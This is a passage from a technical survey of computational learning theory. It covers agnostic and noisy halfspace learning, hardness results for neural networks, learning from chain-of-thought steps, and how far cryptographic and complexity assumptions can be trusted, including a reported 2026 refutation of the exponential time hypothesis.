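All the evidence that DNF formulas are hard to learn is therefore also evidence that conjunctions are hard to learn agnostically, even if the learner may output any kind of hypothesis. Adam Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio found an algorithm whose running time is exponential in about √n rather than n. It uses linear programming to find the polynomial p of a given degree that minimises the average distance |p(x) − y| from the labels, and predicts 1 where p(x) passes a threshold. If the threshold is chosen at random between 0 and 1, the prediction is wrong with probability at most |p(x) − y|, so some threshold has an error no greater than the average distance. That average is at most OPT + ε if some polynomial of the same degree stays within ε of the best conjunction on every input. This requires a higher degree than the polynomial method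 for clean labels, where the polynomial only needed to have the right sign.

For learning parities on uniform inputs, wrong labels chosen by an adversary are little worse than random ones. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes a known reduction that converts this agnostic problem into one with randomly flipped labels, which Blum, Kalai and Wasserman's algorithm can solve.

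### Halfspaces under noise

Halfspaces are learnable when each label has a 49 percent chance of being flipped, but they can become unlearnable if an adversary chooses which 1 percent of labels to change. In 2006, Feldman, Parikshit Gopalan, Khot and Ashok Ponnuswami proved that it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that fits 51 percent of a sample, even if some halfspace fits 99 percent. Venkatesan Guruswami and Prasad Raghavendra also proved this that year.

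Those theorems apply to learners that must answer with a halfspace. Daniely removed the restriction in 2016, assuming that random systems of equations modulo 2, with K unknowns per equation, are hard to refute. Under that assumption, no efficient learner noticeably beats random guessing, whatever form its answer takes, even when the best halfspace classifies almost every example correctly. In 2023 Tiegel derived a similar result from worst-case lattice problems. *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (2026) confirms that the distribution-free problem remains hard even for weak learning.

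Knowing the distribution of the inputs helps somewhat. If they follow the Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution in d dimensions, fitting polynomials can reach error OPT + α in time of about d^(1/α²), so halving α quadruples the exponent. The same paper reports that statistical-query learners cannot do essentially better, and that all algorithms need nearly as much time if learning with errors takes close to exponential time. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) proves hardness under that assumption even for halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin. For these halfspaces, a learner can run in polynomial time if it only has to reach a constant multiple of OPT, plus α.

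Massart noise lies between random flips and agnostic learning. Each input x has its own flip rate η(x), from 0 up to a limit η below 1/2, and the learner is not given these rates. Kearns's correction fails because there is no single rate to put into the formula. For years nobody had an efficient distribution-free algorithm that did even slightly better than chance on halfspaces with this noise. In 2019 Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos found one that reaches error η + ε.

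Their algorithm uses a penalty that depends on confidence, measured by |w · x|, the distance of x from the boundary that the weights w define. Let λ be slightly larger than η. A wrong prediction has a penalty of (1 − λ)|w · x|, and a right one has a penalty of −λ|w · x|. The average penalty is a convex function of w, so a computer can minimise it efficiently. The true halfspace is wrong about the label of x with probability at most η, so its expected penalty at x is at most (η − λ)|w · x|, which is negative. The w that minimises the average penalty must therefore make it negative.

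This w may still be a poor rule overall, but there is some distance beyond which it errs less than a fraction λ of the time. Otherwise its error rate would be λ or more beyond every cut-off distance, and adding up over the cut-offs would make the average loss zero or positive. The learner uses w to predict the labels of the inputs beyond that distance, and starts again with the rest. The final hypothesis is a chain of halfspaces, much like a decision list.

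The guarantee is weak when the noise is concentrated. If 1 percent of inputs have a flip rate of 40 percent and the rest have none, the best halfspace has an error of 0.4 percent, but the algorithm is only guaranteed to reach about 40 percent. Rajai Nasser and Tiegel proved in 2022 that no efficient statistical-query learner can guarantee an error below η, even when OPT is tiny. That year, Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane, Pasin Manurangsi and Lisheng Ren showed that if the learning with errors problem is hard enough, no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can improve on η by more than a constant factor.

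As with agnostic noise, assumptions about the inputs make efficient algorithms possible again, but the algorithms' guarantees no longer apply if those assumptions are false. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) therefore studies testable learners for Gaussian inputs.

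## Neural networks and training on worked steps

Neural networks are now the most widely used learners. A network consists of neurons, each of which resembles a halfspace in that it computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. The outputs of one layer of neurons are the inputs to the next. Gradient descent, the usual training method, starts from random weights. It calculates how the average error would change if each weight moved slightly, moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

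A small network can compute an intersection of halfspaces. For example, the mail rule, x1 AND (x2 OR NOT x3), requires that x1 ≥ 1 and x2 − x3 ≥ 0. One neuron can compute max(0, 1 − x1) and another max(0, x3 − x2). Each outputs 0 if the input satisfies its halfspace and 1 if not. An output neuron then computes

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x1) − max(0, x3 − x2)),

which is 1 for suspicious messages and 0 for all others. For k halfspaces with whole-number weights, k + 1 neurons are enough. A learner for networks would therefore learn intersections of halfspaces, even if it only came close. If its average squared error were 1 percent, rounding its outputs to 0 or 1 would give the wrong label on at most 4 percent of inputs, because each wrong label costs at least 1/4.

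The evidence that intersections of a growing number of halfspaces are hard to learn also applies to small networks. *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* shows that the hardness remains even without the output neuron. In the DNF formulas that Daniely and Vardi built from local generators, each example satisfies at most one term, so a sum of neurons, one for each term, computes the formula. Under a conjecture about one particular generator, they also showed that learning networks with k hidden neurons takes time at least proportional to n^(k/21). This bound is polynomial for every fixed k, but it reaches n^10 at 210 neurons.

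### Simple inputs

These proofs use specially constructed inputs, but Daniely and Vardi showed that networks with three layers of ReLU neurons remain hard to learn even when the inputs follow a simple Gaussian distribution. Their proof turns Boolean examples into Gaussian ones by replacing each bit with a random number from the bell curve, positive if the bit is 1 and negative if it is 0. If the bits are uniformly random, the new inputs are exactly Gaussian.

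A network can recover the bits with a steep ramp that rises from 0 to 1 near zero, except when a number falls on the sloped part. To handle those cases, the network outputs max(0, y − penalty), where y is the original label and the penalty is large whenever a number falls on the slope. The penalty depends only on the input, so anyone who has the Boolean examples can compute it and produce correctly labelled Gaussian examples. A learner for these networks would therefore also learn the Boolean function.

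In *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022) showed that this conversion needs only two hidden layers. They proved, without any hardness assumption, that no efficient statistical-query learner can learn networks with two hidden layers on Gaussian inputs. They also proved that no polynomial-time algorithm of any kind can do so if "learning with rounding", a variant of learning with errors in which rounding replaces the random errors, takes more than quasi-polynomial time.

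Networks with a single hidden layer can be easier to learn. Chen and colleagues listed as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a sum of ReLU neurons with positive coefficients on Gaussian inputs. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) found one in *Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time*. Since max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2, their learner can subtract the linear part, leaving a sum of terms |w · x|, one for each hidden direction w. To find these directions, it picks a random direction u and computes averages that weight each w in proportion to a high power of |w · u|. If |w · u| is 0.3 for one hidden direction and 0.2 for another, the tenth power gives the first 58 times the weight of the second. The learner then refines the directions it finds and discards duplicates.

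The method fails for sums with negative coefficients because the terms can cancel. No one knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn those sums when the neurons have no added constants and the labels are exact. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is hard when the neurons have added constants and the labels are slightly noisy, assuming a standard lattice problem is hard.

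### Why does training work at all?

In practice, gradient descent learns many useful functions from classes that no efficient algorithm can learn in general. This is possible because a class is hard if every efficient algorithm fails on at least one of its members. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, point out that an explanation of deep learning cannot be right if it would work equally well for every target function. Practical tasks must have some property that the hard ones lack.

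Daniely and Vardi proved in 2020 that two-layer networks are hard to learn even when their weights come from some natural random distributions, assuming that random K-SAT is hard to refute. Hard targets are therefore not just rare cases like the networks with secret keys in the earlier proofs, at least when the inputs can be unusual.

Neural networks may succeed on real data because the data have structure that connects the inputs to the labels. For instance, a function of 1,000 variables may depend on only a few directions in the input space. *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* (2025) proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent can learn typical functions of this kind on d-dimensional Gaussian inputs with about d examples and d² steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Nobody has shown that real images or texts have a structure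 that guarantees success.

Practitioners also train networks much larger than the task requires, which often helps. But size alone cannot explain the success of training, because the hardness results hold even when the learner may answer with any rule that is quick to evaluate, including an enormous network.

Furman and colleagues studied why training is hard in tree tensor networks, a simplified relative of neural networks that can also represent parity functions. Training can get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error. They proved that for any target these networks can represent, every local minimum with the smallest possible weights is a perfect solution. Hard targets instead cause trouble because the error can be nearly flat. For the parity of n bits, the error around a half-learned solution decreases only at order n/2 or higher in the size of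 the weight change, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow.

### Training on parities

Experiments with neural networks show the same difficulty. In 2017, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah trained networks with ten hidden neurons per input bit to learn parity functions, which much smaller networks can compute. Performance fell as the number of bits grew, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. Gaussian elimination solves the same problem from a few dozen examples.

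The gradient explains why. With squared error, the labels affect a weight's gradient only through the average of the label times the derivative of the network's output with respect to that weight. If the label is a parity, this average is one of the derivative's Fourier coefficients. The squares of all 2^n coefficients add up to the derivative's average square, so if that is 1, a typical coefficient is no larger than about 2^(−n/2). For 30 bits this is about 0.00003, and distinguishing it from sampling noise takes about a billion examples. For 100 bits it is about 10^−15, which can disappear when the computer rounds the gradient.

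If the parity involves only k of the n bits, there are far fewer possibilities. With n = 50 and k = 3 there are 19,600, so the average can be as large as 1/140. Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, found that many kinds of network learn such parities. Their accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then jumps. On small problems the jump comes after about n^O(k) steps, which is close to the limit for statistical queries.

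"Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" showed that the network steadily strengthens the right weights during the long plateau, before its accuracy improves, so it isn't searching at random. For example, suppose there are five bits, written as 1 and −1, the label is x1x2, and a ReLU neuron starts with equal positive weights. The neuron's derivative is nonzero only when most of the bits are 1. The push on each weight is the average of the label times the derivative times that weight's bit, which is 3/16 for x1 and x2 and −1/16 for the other three. With n bits, for odd n, the push on the relevant weights is n − 2 times as strong as the push on the others.

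### When gradients are only averages

Gradient descent on a whole sample uses only averages over the examples, so Kearns's theorem that parities cannot be learned from statistical queries applies to it. Stochastic gradient descent, the method used in practice, computes each step from a small batch or even a single example. A step on a single example changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of that example's input, so the weights can store the example. According to Furman and colleagues, Emmanuel Abbe and others showed that the statistical query limit still applies to small batches if the gradients are not too precise for the batch size.

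Without that restriction, gradient training can in principle learn anything that any efficient algorithm can. Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that for every class some polynomial-time algorithm can learn, including parities, a network of polynomial size can learn it by training on one example at a time. They designed the network's connections and starting weights so that training carries out the other algorithm's steps, and nobody would build such a network for practical use. Their theorem shows that the failure on parities comes from the usual way of training. The results based on cryptography, however, rule out every efficient algorithm, so they hold for any efficient training method.

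### Showing every step

Valiant's robot had to be taught "trunk" and "tusk" before "elephant". Language models, which produce text one piece at a time, now get similar help from worked solutions in their training data. Researchers call the steps that lead to an answer a chain of thought.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of training mathematically. A rule reads a string of bits and outputs one more bit, which is added to the string. It does this T times, and the last bit is the answer. The learner sees either inputs with their final answers, as in ordinary PAC learning, or the complete string for each input.

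To see why the steps help, take the parity of two bits, which no halfspace can compute. A circuit with three halfspaces can, by working out the OR and the AND first:

| Input | OR | AND | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A learner that sees only the last column has to guess what the hidden gates compute. If it sees all the columns, it can learn the three gates separately, because each is a halfspace over earlier columns. The OR is 1 when x1 + x2 ≥ 1, the AND when x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and the answer when OR − AND ≥ 1. Linear programming can find each halfspace.

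The parity of 30 bits takes 29 such blocks, or 87 gates. To get 95 percent accuracy, the learner fits each gate's rule with error at most 0.05/87, measured on correct strings. The probability that at least one rule makes a mistake on a new correct string is then at most 5 percent. If none does, the learner's steps match the correct ones, so there are no early mistakes to spread. This guarantee covers the whole chain of steps, the stricter standard that *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) uses. The same argument works for any circuit of halfspaces. It doesn't contradict the cryptographic results, because someone who can see every intermediate value of a decryption has far more information than an eavesdropper.

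Eran Malach proposed this scheme in 2023, with a separate rule for each step. The number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, T. Joshi, Vardi and colleagues used the same rule at every step, as language models do. For halfspaces that read the last d bits, the number of examples then grows roughly like d log T. With d = 100 and T = 1,000, ignoring constant factors, this is about 1,000 examples, compared with 100,000 for separate rules. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran later removed the dependence on T in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026).

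About d² examples, or 10,000, that give only the final answers would also be enough to determine a good rule. But finding that rule would take too much computation if constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn, because one halfspace applied repeatedly can simulate such a circuit.

### One neuron is enough

Using a single rule makes the construction by Joshi, Vardi and colleagues very large. To imitate a circuit with 100 inputs, 100 gates and five layers, it may need a halfspace with about 2 × 10^12 weights. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (Magen, Joshi and Vardi, 2026) reduces the number to about ns + s² for n inputs and s gates, regardless of the number of layers. For the circuit above, that is about 20,000 weights, ignoring a constant factor.

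The difficulty is that the neuron attaches each weight to a distance, such as "the bit three places back", so connections that span the same distance must share a weight. If three gates produce their values at steps 1, 2 and 3, the connection from the first gate to the second and the connection from the second to the third both span one place. At steps 1, 2 and 4, the distances are 1, 2 and 3, and each connection gets its own weight. For four gates, steps 1, 2, 5 and 7 work. Mathematicians call such a set of numbers a Sidon set, and a Sidon set of s numbers can be found with none larger than about s². At the unused steps the neuron outputs 0.

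A single neuron can carry out any polynomial-time computation, and linear programming can learn the computation from complete strings of its steps. If one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every such computation from the answers alone. Magen and colleagues trained an image classifier on 45,000 pictures, then recorded all its internal values on 4,000 pictures and fitted one ReLU neuron to them. The classifier was right on 72.15 percent of test images and the neuron on 72.11 percent, and they agreed on 99.5 percent. But the neuron had access to every internal value of the computation, while a written solution usually leaves out many of its author's steps. The theorem does not cover such incomplete solutions.

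### Lessons in order

Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan had used the same principle in 1988, with a teacher who breaks a complicated concept into simpler ones and teaches one per lesson. Each simpler concept corresponds to a gate of a Boolean circuit, and the examples in a lesson are labeled for that gate alone. The learner must compute the values of the earlier gates using what it learned in previous lessons, so a small mistake in the first lesson could corrupt the data for all later ones.

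Rivest and Sloan prevented this by allowing the learner to answer "I don't know". For each gate, the learner keeps every simple rule that fits the examples and answers only if all these rules agree. Its answers are never wrong, and with enough examples it rarely says "I don't know". Learning from a chain of thought avoids the problem because each training example includes the correct values of all the earlier gates. However, this requires someone to label every gate on every example, while Rivest and Sloan's teacher can use different examples for each lesson.

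### Several teachers

In both schemes, a single circuit produces the steps, but real collections of worked solutions combine many sources. For example, MathInstruct, a training set for mathematics, mixes explanations in words with computer programs. In April 2026, Joshi and colleagues asked whether training still works in the repeated-halfspace model when the examples come from several sources that always reach the same correct answer but take different steps.

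In the first setting Joshi and colleagues studied, which source writes a solution depends on the question, and the learner knows which source wrote each solution. It can fit a separate rule to each source, but it does not know which rule to trust on a new question. They proved that two sources are enough to make learning infeasible, even if the learner only has to do slightly better than chance.

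The proof uses the lattice-based cipher described earlier, whose decryption test checks that a sum S avoids every forbidden range. One source of worked steps makes these checks, which all output 1 when the answer is yes. The other looks for a permitted range, such as 3/4 to 5/4, that contains S, and its checks all output 0 when the answer is no. If the first source explains only the yes cases and the second only the no cases, anyone could write the steps from the answers alone, so an algorithm that could learn from them would break the cipher.

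In the second setting, a random source writes each solution and the learner isn't told which. Suppose three sources check the permitted ranges in different orders. If the answer is yes, exactly one check outputs 1, and it is equally likely to be the first, second or third, so the steps again reveal nothing more than the answer. But an efficient learner could succeed with a modest number of solutions known to come from the same source. The proof needs the number of sources to grow with the size of the problem, though Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough.

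Both results assume either that certain lattice problems take close to exponential time even on quantum computers, or that local pseudorandom generators can produce outputs of any polynomial length. The results apply to distribution-free learning, so they don't show that a typical mixed data set is hard to learn from.

In the first setting, however, an efficient learner can produce one candidate solution per source, at least one of which is usually correct. Joshi and colleagues also gave an efficient learner that can choose which questions to have explained. It works as long as a single source answers each batch, even if the source changes between batches. The learner fits a rule to each small batch, then uses boosting to select later batches and combine the rules into an accurate majority vote. The number of explanations it needs from any one source does not depend on the accuracy required,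 although it still needs many more questions with only their final answers.

This algorithm assumes that every source's steps are complete and correct. Joshi and colleagues leave open when a learner can succeed with solutions that are missing some steps.

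## How far the hardness assumptions can be trusted

A few limits on learning, such as Kearns's theorem about parities and statistical queries, need no unproved assumption. Nearly every limit on polynomial-time algorithms in general does need one. One of these assumptions, the exponential time hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026.

### Stronger and weaker assumptions

The weakest assumption in use is RP ≠ NP. If fast randomised algorithms could solve every problem in NP, they could also factor integers, recover noisy parities and recognise unsatisfiable formulas, so all the other assumptions would be false.

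The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption, and several more specific assumptions imply it. If factoring is hard, multiplying two large random primes is a one-way function. Noisy parities give another if it is hard to recover a secret parity from random inputs and their noisy labels, since generating such data is easy. Hard lattice problems give one in the same way, through learning with errors. Nobody has shown that factoring, lattice problems and noisy parities are equally hard, so one of these assumptions could fail while the others survive.

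The random K-SAT assumption is hard to place in this order. A one-way function needs hard problems whose maker knows the solution, as someone who multiplies two primes knows the factors, but a random formula with many clauses has no solution.

| Assumption | Also implies | Limits on learning that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| RP ≠ NP | | No efficient proper learner for k-term DNF formulas or decision trees |
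| One-way functions exist | RP ≠ NP | No efficient learner of any kind for all small circuits |
| Factoring is hard | One-way functions exist | The same for formulas, finite automata and constant-depth threshold circuits |
| Lattice problems are hard | One-way functions exist | The same for intersections of many halfspaces and, in a stronger version, for decision trees and juntas |
| Noisy parities are hard | One-way functions exist | The same for parities with flipped labels and, in a sparse version, for DNF formulas |
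| Random K-SAT is hard to refute | RP ≠ NP | The same for DNF formulas with slightly more than log n terms |
| Exponential time hypothesis (false) | P ≠ NP | Specific running times, mostly for proper learners |

Servedio's main distinction is between worst-case and average-case assumptions. Worst-case assumptions like P ≠ NP support limits on learners that must answer in a particular form. Limits on learners that can answer in any form have needed stronger, average-case assumptions.

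Some assumptions can also be made stronger or weaker. In one version, *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* assumes that learning with errors in dimension d takes time 2^(d^β), for some β between 1/2 and 1. Decision trees with n leaves then take more than 2^((log n/log log n)^(2β)) steps to learn. With β = 0.9, the exponent grows like (log n)^1.8, apart from the log log n factor, so the bound is well above polynomial. As β falls to 1/2, the bound drops below polynomial. An algorithm for learning with errors that took 2^√d steps would therefore remove this limit on decision trees, even though learning with errors would still be far from easy.

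### What the exponential time hypothesis was

Trying every assignment to the n variables of a 3-SAT formula takes 2^n steps, and decades of work had reduced this to about 1.31^n. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that such improvements have a limit, meaning that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

OpenAI announced a refutation on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) bears the same date. Both algorithms are deterministic, and they solve a harder problem than 3-SAT, since they count a formula's satisfying assignments instead of only deciding whether one exists. As Brunner and colleagues report, they take

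2^O(n log log n/√log n)

steps, for 3-SAT and for any other fixed clause length. The factor that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so for large enough n the running time falls below 2^(εn), whatever ε is. Both companies verified their results in Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. OpenAI's Lean theorem has a slightly weaker bound than its paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

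The factor shrinks extremely slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it is 0.75 for n = 2^64 and doesn't reach 0.1 until n is about 2^20,000. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the parameters in OpenAI's paper to calculate when its algorithm starts to do more than exhaustive search. The version that achieves the bound above is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. A simpler version in the main text needs at least 2^(10^10) variables before it does more than that. No computer could store a formula that large, so the refutation makes no difference to the SAT solvers that engineers use.

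The saving is also easy to lose when translating another problem into 3-SAT. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that vertex cover now has a subexponential algorithm, because its translation needs few enough extra variables. But if the solution must be connected, a natural translation uses about n log n variables. The exponent of the running time is then about n√log n × log log n, which is slower than trying every set of vertices.

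A learner that used the new algorithms would have the same trouble. Take the earlier example of circuits with 1,000 gates and 302,000 examples. The obvious way to write "some circuit fits these examples" as a formula uses a variable for each gate's value on each example, or 302 million variables. There are only about 2^21,800 such circuits, so the new algorithms would have to reduce the exponent from 302 million by a factor of nearly 14,000 just to match a learner that tries every circuit.

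### Which limits on learning are affected

The refutation removes the premise of four results described earlier. They are the exponential lower bound of Blanc and colleagues for learners with too few examples, two lower bounds for learning decision trees from random examples, and the theorem of Cavalar and colleagues on monotone circuits.

Some of these lower bounds still hold under the weaker hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues recommend. It goes back to a 1990 conjecture by Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt that satisfiability on inputs of length L takes more than 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for every ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because log log n/√log n shrinks more slowly than n^(−ε) for every ε > 0. Brunner and colleagues proved that the conjecture is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with n variables, and that a typical lower bound derived from the exponential time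 hypothesis still holds under it with a slightly smaller exponent. For example, if a polynomial-time reduction turns a formula of size s into an instance of another problem of size N = s^b, the conjecture implies that solving that problem takes more than 2^(N^(1/b − ε)) steps.

How much of a result survives under the older assumption depends on how much slack its proof left. The theorem of Cavalar and colleagues had enough to survive in the slightly weaker form given earlier. The lower bound of about n^(log log s) for decision trees had much less. When s is a power of n, this bound corresponds to formulas with only about log n × log log n variables. Raising that number to the power 1 − ε gives less than log n, so the older assumption gives no lower bound above polynomial time.

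Results that assume only RP ≠ NP are unaffected, since the new algorithms still take much longer than polynomial time. Koch and colleagues' proof about decision trees starts from vertex cover, which is still NP-complete even though it now has a faster algorithm. Their theorem's implications for slower learners mostly still hold. For instance, the randomised version of Stearns and Hunt's conjecture still rules out the learner mentioned earlier that takes 2^(n^0.4) steps.

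Their conjecture could also be false. Brunner and colleagues suggest weaker replacements, the next being that satisfiability takes at least 2^(L^β) steps for some β > 0. If satisfiability had a quasi-polynomial algorithm, this assumption would be false too. A consistent circuit could then be found in quasi-polynomial time, making all small circuits learnable in that time, and cryptography could rule out only slightly faster learners.

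### Why random formulas are still hard to refute

The new algorithms refute random K-SAT formulas, because a count of zero satisfying assignments proves a formula unsatisfiable. But they need almost 2^n steps, while the assumption behind the hardness of learning DNF formulas concerns polynomial-time algorithms.

For the formulas that matter to learning, much faster algorithms were already known. In 2017 Prasad Raghavendra, Satish Rao and Tselil Schramm showed that random formulas can be refuted faster when they have more clauses. With K = 10, a random formula with about n^5 clauses can be refuted in polynomial time. With only n² clauses, their method takes about 2^(n^0.75) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Longer clauses make the problem harder, so for K = 42 and n² clauses the time rises to about 2^(n^0.95). Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's proof can use any K, so a subexponential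 algorithm for each K doesn't contradict its assumption. Contradicting it would require a single exponent d such that, for every K, random formulas with n^d clauses can be refuted in polynomial time.

This assumption still calls for caution, because the broader version from 2014 was refuted after about a year. Nobody has derived the current version from the hardness of a worst-case problem, as Regev did for learning with errors, so confidence in it comes mainly from the failure of known methods to refute it.

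### Factoring

The fastest published method for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers is the number field sieve. The exponent of its running time grows roughly like n^(1/3) for an n-bit number, so it is far faster than exhaustive search but far slower than polynomial time.

In 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues used the number field sieve to factor RSA-250, an 829-bit number from a public list of challenges. By the usual estimate of the sieve's running time, factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 200 times as much work as RSA-250, and a 2,048-bit number more than 200 billion times as much. Faster hardware shortens the computation at every size but doesn't change how quickly the work grows with the length of the number.

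Results about learning depend on that growth. If N has 829 bits, Kearns and Valiant's examples have about 692,000 bits, so anyone who can repeat the 2020 computation can learn their decryption functions at that input length. But their theorem is about what happens as the length increases without limit, and only an algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly could contradict it. A record at a fixed length matters more to someone who wants to know whether a particular learning task of a particular size is feasible, which the theorem doesn't address.

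However, Peter Shor found a polynomial-time factoring algorithm for quantum computers in 1994. The earlier example, N = 55, shows how it works. The remainders of 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on after division by 55 repeat every 20 steps, and 2^20 leaves the remainder 1. So 55 divides 2^20 − 1, which equals (2^10 − 1)(2^10 + 1). Since 2^10 leaves the remainder 34, the two factors leave 33 and 35. The greatest common divisor of 33 and 55 is 11, and that of 35 and 55 is 5. For large N, finding the length of the cycle is the hard part, and the only part that needs a quantum computer.

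A large quantum computer could factor numbers quickly, so limits on learning that assume factoring is hard don't apply to learners that have one. Lattice problems and noisy parities have no known fast quantum algorithm, so the limits based on them may still apply.

*Implications of Sub-Exponential Counting for Quantum Advantage* (2026) explains that simulating a quantum circuit, such as the one in Shor's method, on an ordinary computer reduces to counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula, but concludes that the new counting algorithms probably don't change much. They don't help with factoring. Even if the formula needed only one variable for each of the n bits of N, the exponent in the running time would be almost n, far more than the sieve's n^(1/3).

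A flaw in one cipher or a faster attack at one key size would not affect the theorems on the limits of learning, but a polynomial-time algorithm for learning with errors would falsify the assumption behind most of the recent ones.

### Could P ≠ NP be enough?

Basing every limit on P ≠ NP or RP ≠ NP would be much safer, but the hardness of factoring and lattice problems can't easily be tied to either. A number's prime factors are a short proof of whether it has a factor below a given bound. If factoring were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. Much the same applies to the lattice problems that cryptographers use.

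Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found an obstacle to reducing satisfiability directly to learning. In a simplified version of their argument, suppose that the reduction turns a formula F into a program that flips coins and outputs a labelled example. If F is satisfiable, some small circuit produces all the labels, and if not, no learner can predict them. An efficient learner for small circuits would then decide whether F is satisfiable.

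Most NP-hardness proofs for learning don't use the fact that the learner's rule is quick to evaluate. When F is unsatisfiable, such a proof must make the labels unpredictable even for arbitrarily slow rules. The input then can't determine the label, so two sequences of coin flips must give the same input with opposite labels. Anyone can check this by running the program on both sequences. If F is satisfiable, no such pair exists, because one circuit produces all the labels. The pair is therefore a short proof that F is unsatisfiable, and the hierarchy collapses again.

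In the remaining case, the input determines the label but no fast program can compute it. The example-producing program must then be hard to run backwards, because anyone who could recover the coin flips from the input could rerun the program and get the label. Such a reduction would turn the worst-case hardness of satisfiability into a weak kind of one-way function, a result cryptographers have wanted for decades. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao also considered reductions that consult the learner in a fixed number of rounds, where the questions in each round depend on the answers from the previous one. These would turn any NP problem that is hard on average into a one-way function.

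Cavalar and colleagues point out that more general reductions remain possible. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that a version of the learning problem is NP-hard under randomised reductions, but only for learners whose answers are programs slightly longer than the shortest one that fits. Extending the result to learners allowed much longer answers seems to need new ideas. If NP problems are hard only on rare inputs, small circuits can be learned whenever a fast program generates the examples. A proof that P ≠ NP makes such learning hard would therefore also have to show that P ≠ NP makes some NP problems hard on typical inputs.

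### Cryptography from hard learning problems

Conversely, in 1993 Avrim Blum, Merrick Furst, Michael Kearns and Richard Lipton showed how to build cryptography from classes that are hard to learn on average.

Suppose that a class contains 2^100 rules on 100-bit inputs, and that no fast learner can predict a randomly chosen rule on random inputs even slightly better than chance. Choosing one rule and 1,480 inputs takes a seed of 148,100 random bits. The inputs and their labels together make 149,480 bits, which is 1,380 more than the seed, yet no fast test can distinguish them from random bits. If a test could, its probability of accepting would change as the labels were replaced by coin flips one at a time, and the change at some step could be used to help predict a label from the earlier examples. The construction is therefore a pseudorandom generator, which implies that one-way functions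 exist.

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's result gives the other direction, so small circuits are hard to learn on average exactly when one-way functions exist. In 2023 Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima strengthened Blum and colleagues' half of this equivalence. They showed that if one-way functions do not exist, an efficient learner can do nearly as well on average as the best possible rule, even when no rule fits the data exactly.

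Valiant's definition requires a learner to succeed on every target under every distribution. If no efficient algorithm can do this, each one fails on some target, but different algorithms may fail on different targets. Cryptographers need a single way of generating targets that defeats every efficient algorithm. Efficient PAC learning of small circuits could therefore be impossible even if one-way functions don't exist. Nobody has ruled this out, and if it is the case, the cryptographic proofs reach a true conclusion from a false assumption.

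### Learning and refutation

Vadhan's equivalence between learning and refutation avoids this gap because it holds in the distribution-free model. A refuter for a class receives labelled examples and must never reject labels that some rule in the class produces, but it must reject random labels at least half the time. An efficient learner gives an efficient refuter because the learner's predictions succeed on labels from the class and fail on random ones.

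Conversely, a refuter can be turned into a learner. Suppose the refuter uses 1,000 examples, and their genuine labels are replaced by coin flips one at a time. The probability of rejection rises from 0 to at least 1/2 over the 1,000 steps, so at some step it rises by at least 1/2,000. To predict the label at that step, the learner guesses by a coin flip and runs the refuter. It keeps the guess if the refuter accepts and reverses it if the refuter rejects. This prediction is right at least 50.05 percent of the time, and boosting can then raise the accuracy.

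A limit on learning is the same as a limit on efficiently recognising that no rule in the class explains the data. The question of whether learning is hard is therefore meaningful even for nondeterministic algorithms, which can easily find a small DNF formula that fits a sample if one exists, but may be unable to prove efficiently that none does.

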